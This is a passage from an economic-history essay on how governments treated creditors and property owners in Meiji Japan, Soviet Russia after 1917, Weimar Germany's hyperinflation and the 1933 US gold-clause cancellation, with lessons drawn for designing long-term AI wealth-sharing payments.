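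Alternatively, the government may have preferred to buy the samurai off. Officials who did not fear them could have followed Yoshida's view and paid nothing. Yamada argues that the government took care of the lords and able administrators, who could have led a revolt, and left the rest too divided to resist. He also describes government loans to samurai businesses, which continued until 1890. Of 342 such projects in one survey, 46% had good financial results, but even the failures delayed unrest. The loans were cheaper than paying stipends forever, and the government ended them once the danger had passed.

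Satsuma seems to fit the second reading particularly well. Some 35,000 people whose stipends had been legally saleable received ten years' income in bonds at 10%, so their annual income did not fall, and 92% of these bonds went to Satsuma. Much of the government came from there, as did its most dangerous opponents. But the concession added little for the average recipient, who had a stipend of about ¥26.50 and would have kept 94.5% of it on the ordinary terms. If the government meant the concession to prevent unrest in Satsuma, it failed within months.

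The government's treatment of other creditors in the same years is a better test, because they differed in how much they could threaten it. When it took over the domains' debts, it paid foreign lenders ¥3.45 million in cash of the ¥4 million they were owed. It let the domains repay farmers who had paid their taxes in advance, because it feared armed uprisings if they went unpaid. The merchants who had lent to the domains had no foreign government or rebellious villages to support them. Nakamura estimates that the government in effect cancelled about 80% of the domains' debts, and big moneylenders in Osaka went bankrupt one after another. The government also cut the land tax in 1877, partly to keep landowners, who supplied much of the tax revenue, from supporting the samurai rebels.

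This evidence favors a combination of the two readings. The samurai lost their stipends because the state had found other soldiers, and they got more than the merchants because they could still cause trouble. Having friends in government also helped them, as it had helped the English government's lenders. Kido objected to the harsh treatment of the upper ranks while ministers were drafting the 1876 law. The final version improved the terms for stipends of ¥60,000 or more and slightly worsened them for the lower samurai.

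The government probably went on paying after it had crushed the rebellion because of who now owned the bonds. Fear cannot explain those later payments. By the end of the 1870s about 27% of the issue backed national banknotes, and the finance ministry owed money to the nobles' bank. A default would have damaged the currency and ruined lenders the government still used. Samurai who had sold their bonds gained nothing from the continued payments. In 1905 the government issued ¥286,300 of supplementary bonds, less than 0.2% of the 1876 issue, to former retainers and others who had received grossly inadequate compensation or none.

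## Russia's cancelled debts and seized companies after 1917

The Bolsheviks, Lenin's revolutionary socialists, took power in Petrograd in November 1917. Within eight months they had cancelled the debts of earlier governments and claimed the country's land, banks and large factories. Japan's leaders had given the samurai bonds to replace their stipends, but Lenin's government thought most of the owners deserved no compensation. Many of those owners lived abroad, in countries with armies and navies.

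### What owners held in 1917

According to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans*, the Russian state owed 60 billion rubles, 16 billion of it abroad. Russians held the other 44 billion, much of it in short-term treasury notes from the war. They also owned the country's estates, bank deposits and most of its smaller firms.

French savers had bought about four-fifths of the prewar government debt placed abroad, while most of the wartime loans came from the British government. Bonin (2018), in *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*, adds that French investors held about a third of the industrial securities and London investors a quarter. When the French government took a census of claims in 1919, 1.6 million people responded. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, reports that the French had put 15 to 18 billion francs into Russian bonds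 and shares before the war, and that Russian securities made up about 4.5% of French private wealth. Most of these securities were state and railway bonds, which the French government had helped sell to the middle class to strengthen its alliance with the tsar.

These investors had been warned during the revolution of 1905, when the St Petersburg Soviet, a workers' council, announced that it would not allow repayment of loans the tsar had raised while at war with his own people. International Viewpoint quotes a revolutionary's recollection that the Paris stock exchange responded a few months later with a new loan.

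### The decrees

On 8 November 1917, the day after taking power, the new government abolished the landlords' ownership of their estates without compensation. Peasant communities took most of the land, often including plots that independent farmers had fenced off. Harrison and Markevich (2012) point out in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* that this won the Bolsheviks some loyalty in the villages but gave them no revenue or bread.

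Next, the Central Executive Committee's *Nationalization of Banks* (1917), dated 27 December, made banking a state monopoly and merged every private bank into the state bank. The Bolsheviks expected the banks' ledgers to contain all the information they needed to run the economy, and the vaults to hold wealth they could spend at once. Harrison and Markevich call both beliefs illusions. Around the new year the government stopped all interest and dividend payments, and on 8 February 1918 it confiscated the private banks' share capital, according to the list of decrees in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet History*. Russia's stock exchange never reopened under the Soviets, and long-run averages of share returns can easily leave out shareholders' total loss.

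On 3 February 1918 the Central Executive Committee approved the cancellation of the state's debts, backdated to December 1917. Its *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) cancelled all foreign loans "without exception". It also annulled the state's guarantees on other borrowers' loans, which had made railway bonds seem as safe as government ones. Short-term treasury notes kept their face value and became legal tender but no longer paid interest.

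The decree exempted some holders inside Russia. A citizen "of small means" with no more than 10,000 rubles of domestic bonds would receive the same amount of a new Soviet loan. Deposits in the state savings banks stayed in place, and cooperatives and town councils could apply for compensation. Local commissions decided who had small means, and they could cancel savings they considered unearned. The government used the same 10,000-ruble threshold when it abolished private ownership of larger city buildings later in 1918. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Abolition of Private Real Estate* reproduces the rule, which voided mortgages of 10,000 rubles or more on these buildings and turned smaller ones into state loans.

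Inflation made the exemptions nearly worthless. By Harrison and Markevich's figures, prices rose about 7,900-fold between November 1917 and July 1921. A 10,000-ruble deposit held over that period could buy only about as much at the end as 1.25 rubles had at the start.

In June 1918 the government nationalized large-scale industry. Workers had already driven out many factory owners and declared the plants state property. By November 1920 nationalization extended to workshops with one or two workers.

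### Why the bonds kept their price

According to Papers Past's *Russia's Repudiated Loans*, nineteen governments protested against the debt decree in February 1918 and warned that they would later demand redress. Investors in Paris seem to have believed that somebody would pay. Oosterlinck tracked the daily price of a 5% Russian bond issued in 1906. News of a draft decree in January lowered the price from 56% of face value to 50.75% within days, but it was 55% the day after the final decree appeared. The price stayed at or above 45% through the end of 1919 and reached 62.5% that October.

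The loss was larger when measured from before the revolution. A similar bond issued in 1909 averaged 72% of face value in Paris between January 1916 and the repudiation, and 48% over the following eighteen months. In December 1917 the investors' newspaper *Le Rentier* called the market nonexistent because sellers could find no buyers, so many holders could not have sold at the quoted price.

A bondholder could hope to recover money in four ways. The Soviets might change their minds and pay. The Whites, the anti-Bolshevik armies, might win the civil war and honor the debt. New states such as Poland might accept a share of it. The French government might compensate its own citizens, as it had in the 1860s for about half the value of Mexican bonds.

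To separate these hopes, Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck (2005), in *Hope springs eternal… French bondholders and the Soviet Repudiation (1915-1919)*, compared a Russian bond with the 3% rente, the standard French government bond. They used a statistical model to separate unexpected price changes that affected the French market generally from those that affected only the Russian bond, then looked for news that could explain the latter. In 1918 the main shocks came from bailouts or hopes of them, and in 1919 from negotiations with the Soviets and the fortunes of the White armies. The date of a price change does not always identify its cause, however. The 1906 bond rose 5.3% on 26 September 1918, when Ukraine's government promised to advance some interest payments, but the final Allied offensive of the war began the same day.

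*Observing bailout expectations during a total eclipse of the sun* (Bernal, Oosterlinck and Szafarz, 2008) tests whether investors expected a bailout by comparing prices of Russia's 1909 bond in Paris and London. Wartime rules stopped anyone from buying the bond in one city and selling it in the other. Average prices in the two cities were almost identical before the repudiation, but afterwards they were 47.7% of face value in Paris and 44.8% in London. The correlation between daily returns in the two cities fell from 0.56 to 0.12. Russia's prospects were the same for both sets of holders, so Bernal and colleagues attribute the gap to French hopes of a bailout, which British investors had little reason to share.

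But the gap was only about three points, and London buyers still paid nearly 45. Unless they too expected help from their government, most of the price must have reflected hopes of a White victory or a settlement. A chapter in Oosterlinck's later book, *Recent Econometric and Financial Research* (2016), also ranks the civil war as the main influence on prices, but finds that hopes of French repayment mattered most in 1920.

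These hopes had to be strong to support such prices. Ignoring interest, if a White victory would have restored the 1909 bond to its earlier price of 72 and any other outcome would have made it worthless, a price of 48 implies a two-in-three chance of victory. If holders instead saw an even chance that France would pay half the face value after a White defeat, the implied chance of victory drops to about 49%.

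The Bolsheviks encouraged hopes of repayment when they needed peace. In early 1919 they offered to recognize the debt, and Lenin suggested to a French envoy that Russia might pay with natural resources. Bond prices rose after the first such hints but hardly moved after later ones. In March 1920, with the Whites nearly beaten, the trade commissar Leonid Krasin said that the government would never discuss the old debt.

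### Who recovered anything

German bondholders did best at first. The German army advanced deep into Russia in February 1918, and after the peace treaty in March the Soviets recognized their bonds. In August the Soviets agreed to send gold to cover the payments, but Germany lost the war in November.

Other holders depended on their own governments. Japan bought back its citizens' bonds, so they lost nothing, and Italy gave holders Italian state bonds for about half the face value. France paid the interest due in January and February 1918 and stopped after Russia made peace with Germany. It later let holders use unpaid Russian coupons to pay for up to half of their subscription to a French war loan, and they used about 265 million francs of coupons this way.

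Foreign governments soon weakened their position by trading with the Soviets. Britain signed a trade agreement in March 1921 without first settling the debts (text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Anglo-Russian Trade Pact* (1921)). At the Genoa conference in April 1922, the Allies asked the Soviets to recognize the debts and to return or pay for foreign property. The Soviet delegates asked for large credits and presented a bigger counterclaim for damage done by Allied troops in the civil war. During the conference, Germany signed a separate agreement with the Soviets at Rapallo, giving up its claims for seized property on condition that they did not compensate other countries. This gave the Soviets another reason to pay nobody. Bonin reports that they also rejected an offer to delay payment for fifteen years if they recognized the debt. In 1926 they offered France 60 million francs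 a year on condition of new French credits, but no agreement followed.

On 15 July 1986, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped their claims on each other. Britain had claimed £900 million and the Soviet Union £2 billion (*1917 claims settled*, Papers Past). Under the treaty, each government kept the assets on its own territory (FCDO 1986). Britain compensated investors with Russian money frozen in its banks since the revolution, but this covered only about 2% of what they claimed. Registered bondholders did better, presumably because many heirs never filed. Their first payment was 10% of each bond's assigned value (Hansard 1987).

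France settled in 1996–97, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Russia agreed to pay $400 million. (bne IntelliNews' *Russia demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit* gives the sum as 400 million francs, or about $80 million, but the agreement set it in dollars.) That averaged about $1,300 for each of some 300,000 holders. Russia also dropped its claim to imperial gold that had ended up in France. In return, according to The Moscow Times' *France moves to settle tsarist debts*, Russia could issue bonds in France again and join the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, to pursue debts that developing countries owed it.

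The French had invested 15 to 18 billion francs, worth $2.9 to 3.5 billion at the 1914 exchange rate, so the $400 million payment was 12 to 14% of the original sum. The next table compares this with two other outcomes. Its last column shows each payment as a share of what the claim would have grown to at 5% a year from February 1918. The British row assumes that the assigned value was the face value.

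| Holder | Share of face value | Share of compounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in Paris, October 1919 | 62.5% | 58% |
| British holder, first payment in 1987 | 10% | 0.3% |
| French holder, 1997 settlement | 12–14% | about 0.25% |

The French figure is approximate because it covers shares as well as bonds, but it would still be small after any reasonable correction. Dollar prices had risen about sixteenfold since 1914, so even ignoring lost interest, French holders recovered less than 1% of their original purchasing power. American holders never got a settlement, and a US fund has sued Russia for $225.8 billion.

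### Output under War Communism

Historians call the economic system of the civil war years War Communism. The government requisitioned grain, banned private trade in food and ran industry by central order. Markevich and Harrison's *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011) reconstructs national income for the territory that became the Soviet Union. The table gives the results as percentages of the 1913 level.

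| Year | Income per head | Farm output | Large-scale industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 77 | 80 | 73 |
| 1918 | 47 | 61 | 31 |
| 1919 | 41 | 53 | 17 |
| 1920 | 41 | 50 | 17 |
| 1921 | 37 | 45 | 16 |
| 1922 | 43 | 54 | 22 |
| 1927/28 | 97 | 111 | 118 |

About 13 million people died prematurely between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight of them in the fighting of the First World War. The famine of 1921 and the diseases that came with it may have killed more than five million.

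*The case for AI property rights* and other works cite this collapse as proof that seizing property ruins an economy. Markevich and Harrison broadly support that reading. They argue that confiscation and rule by decree disrupted the economy more than the fighting did, since output fell fastest in 1918, before the heaviest battles. Half of the total decline in large-scale industry came that year. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants sowed a fifth less land in provinces with fighting, but they also sowed 12% less in provinces without any. Peasants who expected the state to take their surplus had little reason to grow one. Output also failed to recover as the fighting died down.

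The fall in national income in 1918 is weaker evidence of the harm done by seizing companies than it looks, because other events also reduced income that year. National income includes the services of soldiers, and by Markevich and Harrison's figures, the dissolution of the old army that winter accounts for about a fifth of the year's fall. Factories that had made shells and uniforms lost their main customer. Germany occupied Ukraine, which had supplied most of the grain that fed other regions. The government did not nationalize large-scale industry until June, although workers had begun seizing factories earlier. The statistics for 1918 are also the poorest of the period, and Harrison and Markevich write that the question still awaits a definitive study.

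War alone can also do damage on this scale. Production in the American Confederacy fell by half during its civil war, though the comparison is imperfect because the Confederates were losing and the Bolsheviks won. The farm evidence is the most convincing part of the case against confiscation, since it compares provinces with and without fighting. But it concerns harvests taken from people whose work the state still needed. Cancelling a bond in Paris did not close factories or stop farmers from planting, so the collapse is little evidence of the harm done by the repudiation itself.

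### How the Soviet state survived

The government intensified requisitioning during 1920, while it was winning the war. It abandoned requisitioning in March 1921, after sailors at the Kronstadt naval base and peasants in Tambov province rebelled. Under the New Economic Policy, peasants could sell their surplus again and small private firms could operate. Income per head was almost back to its 1913 level by 1927/28, though Markevich and Harrison estimate that it was still about a quarter below what it would have been if prewar growth had continued. The state kept the banks and large factories throughout and paid the former owners nothing.

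Not paying foreign lenders saved the government a great deal of money. Russia's foreign debt was 13.8 billion rubles, by one 1920s estimate. If those were prewar rubles, annual interest at 5% would have taken about 11% of national income in 1921. The Soviets lost access to foreign bond markets, but they could still pay for imports with gold, exports and trade credit. In 1926 Germany guaranteed much of a 300-million-mark credit for Soviet purchases, even though German investors had lost property in Russia.

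The Soviet Union industrialized, acquired nuclear weapons and lasted until 1991, 73 years after the repudiation. Confiscation still did harm, as millions of its citizens died in the famine of 1921 and in another in the early 1930s, when the state was again taking grain by force. But the people who had ordered the seizures stayed in power. They changed policy in response to rebels who could threaten their rule, while the French bondholders had to wait for a Russian government that wanted to borrow in Paris.

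## Germany's hyperinflation and what savers recovered

Germany paid for most of the First World War by borrowing from its own citizens in marks, which its central bank, the Reichsbank, could print. Unlike Russia's government, Germany's never declared the debt void. But by late November 1923, a war debt of about 154 billion marks was worth 15.4 pfennigs in 1914 money, or less than four American cents. German law treated one mark as equal to any other, so a debtor who paid the stated sum on the stated date had fulfilled the contract.

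### From 4.2 marks to 4.2 trillion

The table follows a bond with a face value of 1,000 marks. Most of the exchange rates are monthly averages.

| Date | Marks per dollar | Value of the bond |
|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | 4.2 | $238 |
| November 1918 | about 8 | about $125 |
| July 1920 | 39.5 | $25 |
| January 1922 | 192 | $5.21 |
| July 1922 | 493 | $2.03 |
| January 1923 | 17,972 | 5.6 cents |
| July 1923 | 353,412 | 0.3 cents |
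| 20 November 1923 | 4.2 trillion | 0.000000024 cents |

At the last of these rates, 42 million such bonds were worth one cent. The government then fixed the exchange rate and replaced every trillion old marks with one new mark, set at the prewar rate of 4.2 to the dollar.

In August 1914 Germany left the gold standard and the Reichsbank began buying government securities with new money. At the end of the war German public finances were not much worse than French ones, according to *The Debt-Inflation Channel of the German (Hyper-)Inflation* (Brunnermeier, Correia and colleagues, 2024). But the Treaty of Versailles then imposed reparations, which the Allies fixed in May 1921 at about 6% of Germany's yearly output. Successive governments feared that balancing the budget through taxes and spending cuts would cause unrest, so they kept borrowing from the Reichsbank, which left its interest rate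 at 5% until July 1922. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and the government printed money to support workers who refused to cooperate with the occupiers. By then inflation was also destroying tax revenue, because taxpayers paid months after they were assessed, in money that had lost most of its value.

Germans disagreed about what caused the inflation. Many officials blamed reparations for pushing down the exchange rate, which raised import prices and forced the Reichsbank to print more money. Reparations certainly made the deficit harder to close, but the government had some control over inflation, since the tax increases of 1919 and 1920 helped to halt the rise in prices for about a year. The government also had little reason to act quickly, because output per head rose by 20% between 1919 and 1922 while Britain and America went through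 a slump. A broad consensus for stopping the inflation formed only once the economy was collapsing.

Savers got little warning. Until June 1922, traders buying marks for delivery a month later agreed to pay slightly more than the current rate, so they were not expecting a large fall. That changed in the week nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau. By then wholesale prices were already about 73 times their prewar level, and the bond had lost 98.6% of its purchasing power. The hyperinflation that followed, with prices rising by more than 50% a month, destroyed only the remaining 1.4%. Even the economist John Maynard Keynes, who expected the mark to fall, lost £20,000 betting against it because foreign buyers supported its price for longer than he had expected.

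### The same thousand marks in a mortgage, in shares and in a house

The bond is a nominal claim, which is a claim to a fixed amount of money. If prices rise to P times their old level, a claim to N marks buys only what N/P marks bought before. A real claim is a right to a thing, or to a fraction of it, whatever its price. Houses and shares are real claims, while bonds, mortgages, bank deposits and most pensions are nominal.

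Someone who had lent 1,000 marks on a mortgage did exactly as badly as the bondholder, even though the land securing the loan was still there. In 1913, mortgage lenders were owed about 40 billion marks, a sixth of all German wealth.

Shares did better but still lost heavily. The economist Constantino Bresciani-Turroni, who worked in Berlin for the Allied Reparation Commission, converted share prices into gold. They reached their lowest point in October 1922, at less than 3% of their 1913 level, so shares that had cost 1,000 marks would have sold for about 27 gold marks. He noted that all of the Daimler motor company's shares were then together worth about as much as 327 of its cars. By the end of 1923, shares had recovered to roughly a quarter of their prewar value, and an investor who had kept those 1,000-mark holdings could sell them for about $60.

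Brunnermeier and colleagues found losses of a similar size using newly collected share prices. The average inflation-adjusted return was negative for every group of firms from 1919 to 1923. An investor who earned the average return each year would have kept about 17% of the starting value in the firms with the least debt and 29% in those with the most. Yet the firms' own accounts show that the real value of shareholders' capital more than doubled over roughly the same years. Historians attribute the gap to uncertainty, fear of heavy taxes on companies, and investors who mistook rising paper prices for real gains. Shareholders also received little income because firms kept their profits, and by 1923 dividends had fallen almost to zero relative to share prices.

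Dilution added to some shareholders' losses, because companies issued many new shares, often at prices far below the value of the assets behind them. Suppose a firm worth 100,000 gold marks has 100 shares and sells another 100 at 100 gold marks each. The firm is now worth 110,000, and each share falls from 1,000 to 550. An existing shareholder who buys one new share for each old one loses nothing, and one who sells the right to buy may be compensated, but one who does neither loses 45%. Many boards also gave friendly holders special shares with extra votes, officially to keep foreigners from buying control. This left ordinary shareholders with less say over the company.

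A family that had bought a house outright for 1,000 marks still had the house. A family that had put 1,000 marks toward a 2,000-mark house and borrowed the rest could repay the loan in worthless marks and own the whole house. Landlords gained less than this suggests, because rent controls made housing almost free for tenants. After 1924, the German states also taxed rented buildings to recover part of what owners had gained on their mortgages.

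### Who gained

The government gained the most of any debtor. To measure the effect on private debtors, Brunnermeier and colleagues digitized the entries for about 700 companies in an annual handbook for German investors. They measured each firm's debts as a share of its assets in 1917, when hardly anyone could have borrowed in expectation of the coming inflation. Using the roughly one-third of firms that reported their number of employees, they then compared how employment changed after 1920 at firms with more and less debt in the same industry.

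Between 1918 and 1922 the workforce grew by about 45% at firms with above-median debt, and by about 15% in the third of firms with the least debt. After adjusting for other differences between firms, a firm with a debt-to-assets ratio 18 percentage points higher employed about 7.5% more people during the inflation, though the data are consistent with effects from close to zero to about 15%. Interest also fell more as a share of expenses at firms with more debt. Both effects were larger where more of the debt was long-term, because lenders could not raise the rate on existing loans.

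The result holds after allowing for exports, political connections and ties to particular banks, and indebted firms did not grow faster in the boom of 1926 to 1928, without inflation to help them. This is good evidence that wealth moved from lenders to the owners of indebted firms. It does not show that Germany as a whole gained, because indebted firms may have grown partly at the expense of other firms, and ruined savers spent less. Banks lost on their loans, and the real capital of 19 of them fell by 54% between 1918 and 1923.

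### The courts and the laws of 1925

Some judges ruled for lenders before the inflation ended. In the spring of 1923, the high court at Darmstadt decided that a lender who had provided gold marks did not have to accept repayment in paper marks. *MEETING MORTGAGES* (1923), a cable report in New Zealand's Evening Post, described the decision as a blow to the basis of the whole German currency system.

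On 28 November 1923, eight days after the exchange rate was fixed, Germany's highest civil court ruled for a lender who had been repaid in depreciated marks. The lender held a 13,000-mark mortgage from 1913 on land in Lüderitz, in the former German colony of South-West Africa. The mortgage fell due in 1920. The landowner sent 18,980 marks to cover the principal and overdue interest, and sued to have the mortgage removed from the land register. The cost of living had risen about tenfold, so the payment bought roughly what 1,900 marks had bought before the war. Two lower courts had sided with the landowner.

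The highest court reversed them, in a judgment translated by the University of Texas School of Law as *RGZ 107, 78* (1923). Section 242 of the Civil Code required debtors to perform their obligations in good faith. The currency laws made paper marks legal tender, but legislators had passed them assuming that paper marks would keep their value. The court held that good faith took precedence where the two conflicted. It set no general rate for revaluing debts. Judges were to consider how much the land had risen in paper marks, how strong the debtor was financially, and what taxes and rent controls applied to the property. The court sent the case back for a decision on those facts.

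This threatened to put every mortgage in Germany into litigation. The government considered banning revaluation, and in January 1924 the association of the high court's judges warned publicly that such a ban might violate good faith. A decree in February instead gave holders of mortgages and corporate bonds 15% of the original gold value and suspended payments on government bonds. Creditors thought this far too little. They had formed a national association, and several parties sought their large bloc of votes in the two elections of 1924. The conservative German National People's Party promised them full revaluation, entered the government in January 1925 and then settled for much less.

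Two laws of July 1925 set the final terms. The new currency, the reichsmark, had the same gold value as the prewar mark, so the table can be read as showing what remained of 1,000 marks.

| Claim of 1,000 marks from 1914 | Settlement in 1925 |
|---|---|
| Mortgage | 250 reichsmarks |
| Corporate bond | 150, plus a right to a share of profits with a face value of 100 for original holders |
| Savings bank deposit | generally at least 125 |
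| Ordinary bank deposit | nothing |
| Government bond, original holder | 125 plus interest, paid by lottery over 30 years |
| Government bond, later buyer | 25, with no interest while Germany owed reparations |

An original holder was someone who had owned the bond since before July 1920. The distinction prevented a windfall for speculators who had bought bonds for almost nothing, but it also hurt savers who had bought shortly after the cutoff.

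These percentages overstate what people received, because they had to wait for the money. Mortgage borrowers did not have to repay the principal until 1932, and they paid interest of only 3% in 1926 and 1927 and 5% from 1928. Discounted at 8% a year to the beginning of 1926, the 250 reichsmarks plus interest were worth about 206. If the government spread its lottery evenly over the 30 years, an original bondholder's 125 reichsmarks were worth about 68 on average, even with interest of 4.5% for each year of waiting.

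Mortgage lenders probably did best because the land still existed and its owner could pay, the courts had already recognized the claim, and the government wanted a uniform rule to end the lawsuits. The law even reopened mortgages that borrowers had paid off since June 1922. Government bondholders had as many votes as mortgage lenders, but the government that owed them money was writing the law. Paying them generously would also have made it harder for the government to convince the Allies that it could not afford reparations. Ordinary bank depositors had claims on banks that had lost much of their own capital.

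The judges stopped resisting once parliament had acted, and in November 1925 the same division of the high court that had decided the Lüderitz case upheld the mortgage law. Creditors who wanted more then had to seek it through politics. Some founded a party for full revaluation, which won 1.6% of the vote in 1928. The court's earlier ruling had strengthened creditors' bargaining position but had not given them a lasting right to the full value of their loans.

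### Promises of money and promises of a fraction

A plan to share AI wealth can promise a sum of money or a fraction of something, such as national output. Suppose a government promises every adult $10,000 a year when output per person is $80,000. If prices triple, the payment buys a third as much, even though the government has kept its promise. Even 2% annual inflation, the usual central bank target, removes 55% of the payment's purchasing power over 40 years.

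Linking the payment to prices would protect it from inflation, but it could still shrink relative to an economy transformed by AI. If prices stay the same while output per person grows tenfold, the $10,000 payment will still buy what it does today, but it will fall from 12.5% of output per person to 1.25%. The recipient may then be less able to afford things that remain scarce, such as land in a good location, and may have less political influence than people whose incomes have grown with the economy. A payment set at 12.5% of output per person would rise with both prices and growth.

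German shareholders kept about a quarter of their prewar value when bondholders had lost everything, which supports promising people a fraction rather than a fixed sum. But the shareholders still lost about three quarters. A citizens' fund with a stake in an AI company could suffer from dilution or go without dividends in the same way, and the company may also earn a shrinking share of the economy's profits. Promising a fraction of national output avoids those problems, but it requires a government to measure output honestly and raise the money each year.

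Promising a fixed sum of money is therefore the weaker design for a payment that may fall due decades from now. It does have one advantage if AI makes most goods cheaper and the central bank lets prices fall, because each dollar then buys more. But the recipient would be relying on the government to allow that, and a heavily indebted government would have a strong reason not to, since falling prices would raise the real value of its debt.

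## American gold bonds in 1933 and Russia's frozen reserves since 2022

American lenders had long protected themselves against the kind of loss German savers suffered. After the inflation of the Civil War era, they began writing a gold clause into nearly every long-term contract, entitling them to a stated weight of gold or its value in dollars. The laws authorizing America's borrowing for the First World War required this clause in every long-term federal bond. In 1933 Congress cancelled all these clauses. In 2022 the European Union and its allies froze the foreign reserves of Russia's central bank. The governments involved had independent courts and mostly good records of paying their debts, so both episodes test how far the law protects a claim when such a government declares an emergency.

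### The end of the gold clause

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, prices had been falling for more than three years and banks were failing. He wanted to raise prices, especially farm prices, by making the dollar worth less gold. On 5 April he ordered Americans to sell their gold to the government at the official price of $20.67 an ounce, and two weeks later he banned most gold exports. He relied on a 1917 law against trading with wartime enemies, which Congress had just widened to cover peacetime emergencies. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) reports that the dollar lost 9.8% against the pound in one day after the export ban.

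The gold clause made a devaluation dangerous for debtors. If the price of gold rose by 69%, a railroad with gold bonds would owe 69% more dollars, but its passengers' fares would not be tied to gold. The administration estimated that gold clauses covered $120 billion of debt, $100 billion of it private, when national income was about $66 billion. Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?*, a summary of research by the economist Randall Kroszner, estimates that creditors could have demanded an extra $69 billion, more than a year's output.

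On 5 June 1933 a joint resolution of Congress declared gold clauses "against public policy". Debtors could now repay any obligation "dollar for dollar" in any legal tender, and the resolution expressly covered the government's own bonds. On 31 January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official price of gold to $35 an ounce.

The old gold dollar contained 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure, so a bond with a face value of $1,000 promised 25,800 grains. The new dollar contained 15 5/21 grains, so the clause entitled the holder to about $1,693. The Treasury paid $1,000, a loss of 41% measured in gold. People who had kept gold coins at home did no better if they obeyed the April order, because they sold at the old price and the government kept the later gain.

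An investor who had bought the bond during the war lost no purchasing power. Consumer prices were about a tenth lower in 1934 than in 1918, so the $1,000 repaid bought more than the $1,000 lent would have bought in 1918. This became important when the bondholders went to court.

### *Perry v. United States*

John M. Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty Bond issued in 1918, which the Treasury called for repayment in April 1934. He asked for gold, then for $16,931.25 in ordinary money, and sued when the Treasury offered $10,000. The Supreme Court heard his case in January 1935 along with three others concerning a railroad bond, a mortgage debt and a gold certificate.

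The Court decided all four cases in the government's favor on 18 February. It ruled on the private debts in *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio R. Co.*, relying on Congress's broad authority over revenue, finance and currency. It held that private parties could not escape that authority by contract.

Perry's bond raised a harder question, because the government was breaking its own promise. In the main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States", and that Congress cannot use its separate power over money to cancel what it promised the lender. If Congress could change the standard of payment, he argued, it could also change the amount, and its credit would be "an illusory pledge". Hughes added that the Fourteenth Amendment forbids anyone to question the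 validity of the public debt, and concluded that Congress had exceeded its powers.

Perry still got only his $10,000. Hughes treated damages as a separate question and said a plaintiff can recover no more than his actual loss. Congress had lawfully withdrawn gold coins from circulation and restricted their export, so even if the Treasury had given Perry gold, he could have used it only as ordinary dollars inside the United States. Perry had not tried to show that his dollars bought less than before, and Hughes thought paying him the extra $6,931.25 would enrich him unjustly. The Constitution requires compensation for property taken for public use, but the Court regarded the limits on gold as a condition that had always come with owning coins.

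This reasoning is circular in one respect, since Perry's loss disappeared only because the same government had already closed the gold market. Justice Harlan Stone, who gave Hughes the fifth vote, came close to saying so. He called the refusal to pay a repudiation and wrote that it would not help Perry, "to whom we deny any remedy", to hear that he had an inviolable right. He also pointed out that Congress could withdraw permission for such lawsuits, as it did that August. In *Gold Clause Cases*, McReynolds wrote for the four dissenters that the measures would bring about confiscation and repudiation. Eight of the nine justices therefore thought Congress had no power to break its promise to Perry, but five voted to let the Treasury pay him only the face value.

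Germany's highest court had also looked at purchasing power in the Lüderitz mortgage case, but German prices had soared while American prices had fallen. The gold clause promised a fixed weight of gold whatever happened to prices, and Stone noted that purchasing power was irrelevant to that promise.

The justices also had reason to wonder whether the president would obey them. Roosevelt had drafted a radio address to give if the government lost, announcing that he could not let the ruling take effect.

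### What investors did next

Kroszner found that corporate bonds rose by an average of 0.89% on the day of the decision, even though it went against lenders. Shares rose by 5% at firms with debt and 3.5% at firms without any. Among firms with debt, the weakest borrowers gained the most. The only securities he found that fell were government bonds with a gold clause.

A lender can gain from giving up part of a claim if the full claim would bankrupt the debtor. Suppose a firm has assets worth $130 and owes $100. If a court raises the debt to $169, the firm fails. If legal fees and disruption then use up a third of its assets, the lenders share about $87, less than the original $100. Gold clauses covered 97% of the value of public industrial firms' bonds, according to *Leverage Risk and Investment* (2024), so a ruling for the lenders could have raised nearly every such firm's debts at once.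 The Treasury was in no danger of bankruptcy, which explains why its bondholders lost.

Kroszner's result is good evidence that enforcing the clauses in 1935 would have hurt many lenders. It doesn't show that lenders gained from the policy as a whole, because bond prices had twenty months to adjust to the joint resolution before the ruling. Shares in firms without debt also rose 3.5%, so much of the day's gain came from general relief about the economy. Edwards (2019), in *Change of Monetary Regime, Contracts, and Prices*, describes the overall result as a very large transfer of wealth from creditors to debtors.

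The Treasury went on borrowing with little trouble. Investors offered to buy 5.2 times as much debt as the Treasury had for sale in the three years before the resolution, and 5.9 times as much in the three years after. Edwards and colleagues found no significant change in demand once they allowed for the size and type of each issue. The Treasury also let many holders of maturing gold bonds exchange them for new bonds without the gold clause, and more than 80% by value accepted. Edwards and colleagues estimate that losing the clause reduced the share exchanged from about 89% to 82%.

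Edwards and colleagues measured the cost of the broken promise by comparing the yields of old bonds that still had the cancelled gold clause printed on them with the yields of similar new bonds without it. The two did not differ before the devaluation. For the rest of 1934, new bonds yielded about 0.05 percentage points more. The gap grew to nearly 0.09 points while the Supreme Court was considering the case and was still 0.08 points after the government won. Investors may have hoped that a later court or Congress would restore payment in gold.

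The calculation used earlier for England can be applied to these figures. A ruler pays if T, the gain from taking, is no more than dB/(1 − d). About $12 billion of gold-clause government debt was outstanding in early 1935, and honoring the clause would have added 69%, so T was about $8.3 billion. The government had also issued $16.5 billion of debt without the clause. Paying an extra 0.084 percentage points of interest on that debt cost about $14 million a year, which is B. With d at 0.95, dB/(1 − d) is roughly $265 million, about a thirtieth of T. The estimate leaves out any loss of trust that raised both yields together, but Treasury yields had stayed roughly flat through 1933.

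After the resolution, yields on dollar bonds issued by Britain, France and Switzerland fell by several percentage points, some to below zero. Edwards and colleagues interpret this one sign of alarm as a flight to safer borrowers. But if many investors had sold Treasury bonds, Treasury yields should have risen.

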